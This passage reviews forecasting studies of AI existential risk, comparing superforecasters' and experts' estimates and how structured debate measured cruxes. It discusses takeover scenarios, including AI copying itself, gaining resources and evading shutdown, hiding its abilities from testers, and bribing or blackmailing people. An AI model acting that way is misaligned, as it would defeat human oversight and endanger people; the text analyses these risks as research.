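In the other study, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters were asked in August 2020 to estimate US deaths from Covid-19 under various policies. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies very similarly (a correlation of 0.83). Their combined median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while the United States reported almost 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, but that year's total had passed 316,000 by the end of September. The forecasters had therefore given consistent answers about policy while all working from too low a baseline. In an anonymous survey afterwards,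 7 of 19 participants admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

### The AI estimates

The median superforecaster put the probability that AI causes human extinction at 0.0001% (one in a million) by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. For a catastrophe at the 10% threshold, the superforecasters' medians were 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. The AI experts' medians by 2100 were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction.

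The superforecasters placed more than 90% of their estimated extinction risk for the century after 2050. This fits with most of them thinking AGI was unlikely before that date, as discussed below.

The two groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen at all. The experts' estimate was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate shows roughly how likely the group thought extinction was if a catastrophe happened. Superforecasters put this at about 18% and experts at about 25%, a fairly small difference.

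The superforecasters gave lower estimates than the experts for most kinds of threat, and the gap was wider for extinction than for catastrophe. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, compared with 6% for the experts as a whole. For catastrophes from any cause, the figures were 9% and 20%. The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, about twice their figure for AI. But they put the chance of nuclear extinction at only 0.074%, a fifth of their figure for extinction from AI.

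Superforecasters gave AI high priority for funding despite these low estimates. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, or a $50 billion budget in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question, except that in the final survey superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest. The institute suggests that superforecasters considered AI underfunded relative to its risk, even if they did not think it deserved the largest total budget. Their extinction estimate alone also justifies some concern, since a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 30 million deaths.

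### What the conditional estimates imply

After the tournament, 78 superforecasters and about two-thirds of the AI experts answered the survey that included the conditional questions. The table compares their answers with their own tournament forecasts, so the superforecasters' starting figure is 0.225% rather than 0.38%.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
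| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

If AI can cause extinction this century only in worlds that have AGI by 2070, dividing the first row by the second gives the probability of AGI by 2070, which is 22.5% for superforecasters and 33% for experts. Any risk of extinction from AI in other worlds would lower these figures. A 0.1% risk, for example, would lower the superforecasters' figure to about 14%.

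These numbers are well below the groups' direct forecasts of AGI. The tournament asked when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The five AI experts who answered gave 46% and 87%. Linear interpolation between the two dates gives roughly 42% by 2070 for superforecasters and 62% for experts, almost twice the implied figure for each group.

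Part of the mismatch may come from definitions. The follow-up survey set demanding criteria for AGI, and Bostrom might announce its arrival well before AI met them. Rounding also matters, because the superforecasters' 1% could stand for anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the implied probability of AGI between 15% and 45%.

Medians can also produce such a mismatch when every individual is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people give these answers:

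| | AGI by 2070 | Extinction given AGI | Extinction overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 0.25% | 0.225% |
| Ben | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chloe | 50% | 10% | 5% |

The median for extinction given AGI is 1% and the median for extinction overall is 0.225%, exactly as in the survey. Dividing the second by the first implies a 22.5% chance of AGI, but the median forecast for AGI is 50%.

There are other signs that the answers are inconsistent. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3% given "transformative AI" by 2070, defined by explosive economic growth. Dividing 2% by 3% implies a 67% chance of explosive growth by 2070, twice the implied chance of AGI. With only 23 experts answering, a few people could shift these medians a lot. The follow-up also asked about human extinction without naming a cause, and many superforecasters probably answered about AI alone. Their estimate was 1%,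 the same as their tournament estimate for extinction from any cause, so a literal reading would mean they thought AGI would make no difference.

The estimates for 2200 suggest that some of the superforecasters' optimism about this century was an expectation that things would take longer to go wrong. Given AGI by 2070, the superforecasters placed two-thirds of their risk after 2100, while the experts placed one-seventh of theirs there. Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 reduced the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' from six to a little over two.

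Expectations about AGI have changed since the XPT. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives. This implies about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly double the XPT's 20.5% by 2050, although the definitions differ. But even if superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, their overall risk estimate would rise only to 1%, unless they also raised their 1% estimate of the risk given AGI by then. An early arrival would be some reason to raise that estimate, because it leaves more of the century for things to go wrong.

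### Better guessers gave lower estimates

Superforecasters and experts who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction than others in their group. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, close to the superforecasters' estimate, compared with 12% for AI experts in general.

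If skill at predicting other people reflects good judgement in general, these lower numbers deserve extra weight. The institute presented this as plausible but unproven, and warned that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

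A more mundane explanation is that people often assume others think roughly as they do. When most participants give low estimates, this habit would make those with low estimates tend to predict the others' forecasts more accurately than those with high estimates, whoever is right about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who considered AI very dangerous overestimated other participants' long-range AI forecasts, as one would expect if this explanation were right. Scoring by squared error would exaggerate the effect, because when the true median is 3%, a guess can be at most three points too low, while a guess of 15% is twelve points too high.

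In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the first resolved questions and found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. Accuracy on those questions therefore gives little guidance about which long-run estimates to trust.

### Who took part

Some of the experts were volunteers. The organisers contacted research groups and university departments but also advertised on blogs and Twitter. The open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked applicants for their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people consider AI a leading threat to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the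 experts who remained were probably unusually committed to the subject.

All this could easily have raised the experts' estimates, because people seldom choose to study a catastrophe they consider impossible. But it does not show whether the superforecasters' estimates were too low. A sample of ordinary machine-learning researchers might have given estimates closer to the superforecasters', but it would also have included more people who had never thought about the question.

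Among the superforecasters, Peter McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most, doubted how expert the experts were. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes him as saying that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. But he saw only a small part of the tournament, and the full report mentions well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories. Another participant, who understood that the organisers had classed them as a superforecaster, said that they weren't one and that only about a third of their group joined in the discussion.

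Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and had put AI extinction at about 33%, did not think bad incentives could explain the low numbers. He reasoned that most of the money was for other things and that everyone understood survival to 2100 would barely distinguish a 0.4% forecast from a 3% one, so nobody had much to gain from distorting an answer. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of bias, but it is less reassuring about effort, because people in that position also have little to gain from working out whether 0.4% should be 0.1% or 2%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the numbers could be too high or too low.

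The background material may also have influenced participants. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, suspected that others had treated the higher published figures as the upper limit of respectable opinion. That could have lowered the estimates of the most worried forecasters. Most superforecasters gave estimates below 1%, so the list would have raised theirs if it had any effect.

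### Four months without agreement

The organisers had hoped that sharing arguments would bring the two groups together, but Karger and Rosenberg (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. Their explanation is that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and feel freer to do so when no outcome is likely to embarrass them soon. This fits the forecasts of the people most worried about AI, which were extreme for the distant future but not for the next few years. A simpler explanation also fits those forecasts, which is that these people expected ordinary progress for a while and danger only once AI became much more capable.

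McCluskey blamed the format, which spread the discussion over 59 questions. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human level to far beyond it. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a deep mystery how AI could ever understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect.

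Other participants mentioned fatigue. Superforecasters and experts had been working for months by the time they met, and they didn't have to keep posting. A long comment thread was also a poor place to work through a disagreement about AGI, and some participants would have preferred to talk.

Alexander gave McCluskey's account a lot of weight. He was tempted to defer to the superforecasters until he read their arguments, which he found familiar and weak, and he lowered his own estimate only to 20–25%. But weak arguments in a comment thread are limited evidence that the estimates behind them are wrong, since people are often better at judging than at explaining. The institute also disputed the idea that superforecasters simply expected AI to stall. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, it pointed out that the two groups made similar forecasts of AI performance on three benchmarks by 2030.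 They disagreed about what such progress would lead to.

When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most of them still didn't want to change their forecasts. Karger doubts that more discussion would have produced agreement. He told Rodriguez and Harris that in a follow-up study on AI alone, people spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

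## Structured debate between sceptical and concerned forecasters

One could still argue after the XPT that its two sides had never properly heard each other's arguments, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* calls the format an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree must state each other's views fairly and work out together what evidence would change their minds.

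### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately picked participants who disagreed about the risk. The eleven sceptics had each put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers, or generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group.

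The organisers paid participants by the hour, for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The concerned participants had no equivalent reading or sessions on the case for scepticism, so the study was a better test of whether sceptics would be persuaded than of whether concerned participants would be.

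Every two weeks, each participant had an hour-long video call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarise what the other believed, and the pair then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative.

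The search produced about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers also drew on a parallel project that asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would be early signs of danger, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers turned the most promising ideas into 33 questions that took up to ten minutes each, and added four that took about an hour each. All but one of the questions were due to resolve by about 2030.

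For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of an existential catastrophe (extinction or unrecoverable collapse) by 2100 if it did. Those two answers and the person's overall forecast determine the probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen:

P(catastrophe given no event) = [P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe given event)] / [1 − P(event)]

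If the result is negative, the answers contradict each other. This happened in six of 647 sets of answers, and the organisers dropped another seven that implied complete certainty.

### How far the forecasts moved

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end.

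Even this small movement owed a lot to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were beginning to take AI risk seriously. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave the response of policymakers or the public as their reason. One of those three went from 60% to 30%, which accounted for more than half of the group's combined fall. The group had eleven members, so its median was the sixth-highest forecast. The person who gave that forecast moved from 25% to 20% because others had reacted to the risk more seriously than expected, and this one change accounts for the fall in the group's median.

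The arguments had some effect. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after the discussions drew attention to futures in which AI takes over but people survive for a long time. Another re-examined how often the arrival of humans drove related species extinct, and found that it happened less often than expected.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, while a sixth increase only corrected a typing error. One sceptic started at 0.000001%, then realised there was perhaps an even chance that events in the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. Expecting to revise a forecast upwards is a sign of a mistake, because a consistent forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to hold later. The sceptic ended at 0.0001%, a hundred times higher, but admitted that the last revision had very little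 logic behind it.

Academics who collaborate with their opponents also tend to keep their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars asked whether such projects had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. But those scholars usually had new experimental results to argue about, whereas the forecasters had mostly old arguments and a few weeks of news.

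### Measuring a crux

An alarming event can be a poor crux if forecasters think it is very unlikely. If AI systems caused a disaster that killed at least 10,000 people or did $1 billion of damage, and then another at least ten times as large within three years, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the sceptics gave such a sequence only a 0.25% chance of happening by 2030, so they expected to learn very little from watching for one.

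To take both things into account, the study used the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to improve their forecast. It relies on logarithmic scoring, where a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. If someone replaces an old forecast p with a new forecast q, and q is right, the expected gain in score is

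D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

VOI is the average of this gain over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is.

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who puts catastrophe at 1% and finds a crux with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic's forecast will rise to 3.37%. If it doesn't, it will fall to 0.41%. The gains are:

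- crux happens: D(3.37%, 1%) ≈ 0.0175
- crux does not happen: D(0.41%, 1%) ≈ 0.0023
- average: 0.2 × 0.0175 + 0.8 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.0053

The most informative question would be whether the catastrophe will happen. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that the answer is yes, which would bring a gain of ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, and a 99% chance that it is no, which would bring a gain of only 0.01. The expected gain is therefore about 0.056. The crux has an expected gain of 0.0053, about 9.5% of that.

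The median score for each person's highest-scoring crux was 9.5% of the maximum among sceptics and 5.3% among the concerned. Both figures are probably too high, because the highest of more than 30 hurried answers is likely to be high partly by chance. No question due to be resolved by 2030 had a median score as high as 2.5% in either group.

The logarithms also give more weight to changes near zero. The sceptic in the example expects to move by about one percentage point on average. A concerned participant at 25% whose crux would move them to either 6.2% or 29.7% expects to move by 7.5 points, yet that crux captures only about 5% of the maximum. The organisers intended this because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often mattered more than one from 15% to 18%. This weighting is reasonable for studying how people think, but a policymaker might care more about the size of the change in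 percentage points.

Very low forecasts also limit how much anyone can expect to learn. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance that they will later hold a forecast of 1% or above, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

### Measuring whether two people would agree more

A question can be informative to both sides and still drive them further apart. The companion measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), is the amount by which two people's disagreement should shrink once they learn the answer. It counts what each would gain in score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts a and b, the two gains add up to

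disagreement = (a − b) × log₁₀(odds of a / odds of b)

In the report's invented example, Alice puts the chance of doom at 60% and Bob at 1%, a disagreement of 1.28 on this scale. They differ because Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and Bob is 99% sure that it isn't. If AGI arrived, both would say 60% and the disagreement would vanish. If it didn't, Alice would stay at 60%, Bob would drop to 0.4%, and the disagreement would grow to 1.53.

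The measure weights these two results by combining Alice's and Bob's probabilities of AGI using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 50%. Their expected disagreement is therefore about 0.77, a fall of 40%. A question is a convergent crux if its VOD is positive, as it is here, and a divergent crux if its VOD is negative.

The organisers found no small set of questions about AI progress that came close to settling most of the participants' disagreement. A few such questions could have done so if the participants had been like Alice and Bob, who agree about what AGI would do and disagree only about whether it will come.

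### What each side wanted to know

The table shows six of the strongest cruxes, with each group's median probability that the event happens by 2030 and the median share of the maximum value of information (VOI) that knowing whether it happens would provide.

| Event by 2030 | Probability: sceptics | Probability: concerned | Share of maximum VOI: sceptics | Share of maximum VOI: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
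| XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
| Major powers formally at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0% | 2.04% |
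| Most people who have studied alignment closely accept a solution in principle | 5% | 5% | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |

Each group's estimates would change most if people like its own members changed their minds. If superforecasters became much more worried, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If the alignment researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not change their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that if they were unconvincing now, a change in their views should not count for much either.

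Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating their peers' opinions as evidence than showing tribal loyalty. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something important has probably happened, even if you can't yet say what. But each side trusts different people. There is also some circularity for the sceptics, since nine of them belonged to the group of superforecasters whose future opinion they were forecasting.

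Apart from questions about their peers, the concerned group mostly wanted to know about progress on alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would invent the means to kill everybody and whether AI would visibly seek power. The report finds no overlap between the two groups' top cruxes, but this depends on the ranking. The question about copying, resources and shutdown ranks eighth by raw VOI among the sceptics' cruxes due by 2030, but second by share of the maximum VOI. It is in the concerned group's top five on either ranking.

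Several common topics of public debate were nearly useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their forecast based on whether US growth averages 4% a year to 2030, whether AI risk becomes a partisan issue, or whether the US government requires tests before an AI system is deployed. Some participants thought 4% growth was too ordinary to prove anything, since the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s.

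The groups were so small that most of the finer rankings mean little. The organisers checked the rankings by repeatedly drawing new samples of eleven from each group, with some people counted more than once and others left out. The concerned group's top questions usually stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but the order of the weaker questions was mostly due to chance.

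### The best shared question

The best convergent crux, the last one in the table, was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, one of the two versions of this question reduced the expected disagreement more than any other question. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

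The report works through one middling pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The two groups' combined probability for the finding is about 22%. Weighting the gaps with and without the finding by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 percentage points, so learning the answer should bring the groups closer by about one point, or 4.5%. On the report's logarithmic measure, the narrowing is 5.35%.

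Blake and Yael would agree more only if the testers found nothing for several years, because Yael would then become less worried. If the testers found cause for concern, the gap would widen, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. For another pair, the question is expected to remove 23% of the disagreement, and a few pairs are expected to end up further apart.

The sceptics' value of information (VOI) for this question is low mainly because most of them thought the finding unlikely. Their median VOI rose about 120-fold when the organisers recalculated it using the concerned group's probabilities for the finding, while keeping how far the sceptics said they would change their forecasts in response. If the concerned group is right about the next few years, sceptics will therefore learn far more from this question than they expect. One sceptic would raise their estimate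 from 0.02% to 5% after a positive finding, reasoning that a self-copying AI able to escape detection would be frightening even if most other systems behaved well.

Some participants did not see such a finding as bad news. One concerned participant would lower their estimate from 60% to 3%. They reasoned that a dangerous and competent system would hide its abilities, and that sensible people would not test one in the open anyway, so a system that showed its abilities had probably been successfully aligned. Other participants thought that a finding would mean the tests worked, or would prompt a useful response from governments.

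The wording was also open to dispute. One sceptic suspected that safety organisations had incentives to declare that a model had technically met the criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement on LessWrong pointed out that, on one reading, the shutdown criterion was much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware, and thought that by human standards it would take a team of engineers. Because of these ambiguities, a worried forecaster may imagine an AI fighting off a government while a sceptic imagines a contrived test that only just satisfies the rules. Their answers would then look like a deep disagreement, even though both might make the same update after seeing the same event.

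The strongest divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Both sides thought the researchers probably would not. If they did not, the concerned group would become more worried and most sceptics would not change their views.

Participants also disagreed about economic growth, although the disagreement did not closely follow the split between the two groups. The only question with a later deadline asked whether explosive growth, as the XPT follow-up defined it, would happen by 2070. It had the highest VOI of any question for the concerned group, at 8.9% of the maximum. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. One concerned participant would change their estimate to 60% if it happened, because growth on that scale would mean that AI had become extremely powerful. Another would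 change theirs to 1%, because the question counted only production by AI under human control, so explosive growth would show that people had learned to control very capable systems.

### Four explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides had not engaged with each other or understood the arguments. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents largely matched what the opponents had written. Seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, although some complained of being misunderstood. The report calls this "moderate" evidence against the explanation in its summary and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength,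 and the organisers themselves judged how well the accounts matched.

The two groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. No single question due to resolve by 2030 would have removed much of the disagreement, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The organisers never asked how people would respond if several surprising things happened together. Ten cruxes that each removed 5% of the disagreement might together remove a lot of it, or very little if they all reflected the same underlying facts. The forecast also covered 77 years, and 2030 was only seven years away, so much of the relevant evidence may come later.

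The organisers found more support for a difference in long-term expectations. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider set of bad outcomes that included mass death and very low well-being, the sceptics' median probability was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. These figures reflect the wider definition as well as the longer period. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary agreed with the concerned group on most things but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The reader therefore found the study's focus on extinction misleading.

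The two groups still disagreed widely about the risk before 2100 when catastrophe was defined less extremely. The sceptics gave a median probability of 1% that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before then, while the concerned forecasters gave 32%. The sceptics' figure was much higher than their estimate for existential catastrophe. The remaining disagreement was about how soon AI would far surpass people, what goals it would have, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well societies would respond.

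The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that a species which had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would soon die out, while the concerned forecasters thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves. The pattern of trust in peers also fits this explanation, since people who disagreed only about a few facts would have more reason to learn from each other's changes of mind.

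But "worldview" is partly a label for any disagreement that the other explanations don't account for. The study did not measure it separately and relied on what participants happened to write and say. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the points of contention into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Sorting the forecasters' disagreements in a similar way would make the worldview explanation easier to test. The study's organisers also noticed that the sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, and speculated about personality, but working hours and habits are weak evidence about why someone fears AI.

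### What 22 people can show

The organisers chose the groups to be far apart, so the size of the gap is not evidence of how divided experts or forecasters are in general. The study also cannot separate forecasting skill from opinion. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, but the organisers had excluded any superforecaster who gave 1% or more in the XPT, and they had looked for concerned participants among people known to a funder that took AI risk seriously.

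The study also had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating. Some participants attributed their changed views to outside events, but people are not always right about what changed their minds, and a debate may affect someone long after it ends.

The answers about cruxes are less reliable than their precision suggests. When the concerned group spent ten minutes considering two escalating AI disasters, its median forecast if those disasters occurred was 37%. When it spent an hour on essentially the same question, the median was 17%, below its starting forecast of 25%. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people evidently thought early disasters would prove AI dangerous, while others thought the disasters would frighten governments into acting in time.

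People may also be poor judges of how events will change their forecasts. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change theirs, but within the same two months, a few of them lowered their forecasts substantially because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

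## Reasons drawn from expectations about AI and society

Most of what the 22 debaters wrote about the risk before 2100 concerned the four disagreements Rosenberg and colleagues identified: how fast AI will advance, what goals it will have, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how society will respond. The XPT's teams had discussed mostly the same issues in 2022, in written summaries that Hadshar collected.

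A forecaster can reach a very low number without giving an extreme answer to any of these questions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that dangerously capable AI arrives well before the forecast period ends, a 10% chance that it acts in ways that endanger everyone, a 20% chance that people fail to stop it, and a 10% chance that the result is extinction rather than a lesser catastrophe. These multiply to 0.1%, which was the sceptics' median at the start of the debate. But the answers are connected, as Carlsmith's premises are, so anyone who imagines a far more capable system will raise several of the numbers together. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how powerful a system people imagine.

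### Capable AI may take a long time to become dominant

Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. When the organisers asked in what year AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". The sceptics' reasons for expecting such a long gap lower the probability that AI, once capable, would gain enough power to threaten everyone.

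The sceptics expected the last 5% of tasks to include a "long tail" of important jobs that still need people, much as self-driving cars handled most situations years before they could handle the rare ones. They also expected robots to lag behind software, because skills that come easily to people, such as handling objects, have proved hard for machines. Without good robots, an AI system would struggle to gain control of mines, factories and land. One sceptic doubted most disaster scenarios simply because they knew how hard it is to keep machines running. An XPT team added that governments, criminals and protesters would attack AI systems by corrupting their training data or sabotaging their data centres, which could slow or sometimes reverse progress.

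Other reasons are about adoption. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision. The concerned group's median was 4%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and changes in how people and organisations work. A breakthrough in methods can happen overnight, but the other two stages have their own speed limits. Factory owners gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. The program AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to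 become better at chess than any human, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar cycle of practice and improvement, because mistakes on the road can kill people.

The limits on AI's use are tightest where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also describe a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Even ordinary use can be widespread but light. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative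 AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

These examples support a forecast of gradual change more directly than they support a low probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor give no probabilities. They describe what they consider the median outcome. A person could agree about the median and still give catastrophe a 10% chance. They also say they do not know what would come after the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than today's but people and organisations remain in control.

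*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that intelligence alone achieves little, which would make it harder for an AI system to take power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to knowledge and institutions built up over many generations. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann's help. A system somewhat smarter than any one person would still be far less capable than a whole society. It might also have no property, wages or legal rights, and it would be competing with people who had AI tools of their own. In some fields, more intelligence may add little, either because people already do well or because the problem, like long-range weather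 forecasting, soon becomes intractable.

Grace concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating with each other. She adds that whether they could take over the world depends heavily on how much thinking they do in total. Systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't, but systems equal to a million present-day civilisations probably could.

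The concerned debaters replied that a system without robots could bribe or blackmail people to act for it, or do its damage entirely through computers. They also argued that human-level AI would speed up AI research, so the period in which systems are only slightly better than people might be short. A commenter on Grace's essay added that once AI is better than people, two AI systems working together will outperform a person using one as a tool. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will push organisations past the usual obstacles to adoption. Another response, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it a technology like earlier ones.

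None of these replies shows that adoption will be fast everywhere, but a takeover would not require that. Hospitals could keep using old statistical methods while an army or an AI company gave its newest system major responsibilities. Even a long delay could also end before the deadline of most long-run forecasts. In the 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters' median year for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, and a 40-year lag, as with electricity, would end in 2087. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason for a low estimate of catastrophe by 2050, but a much weaker reason for a low estimate by 2100.

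### Killing everyone is physically hard

Some forecasters think extinction is less likely than mass death because even an AI that had defeated every army would still have to kill people in remote places. The XPT defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes are thought to number about ten thousand people. A sceptic in the later debate estimated that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming in rural areas.

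Some forecasters doubt that an AI could kill everyone, or that it would have reason to. One sceptic thought that a nuclear war with present stockpiles was highly likely to kill 60% of people but unlikely to kill 99.99%. They said the same of an engineered virus, because news of it would travel fast enough for some people to isolate themselves. An AI that meant to kill everyone would also first need to secure chips, mines and robot factories, and an XPT team expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to attack these before it was ready. Another team argued that even an AI at war with humanity would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. It compared them to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they pose little or no threat to it.

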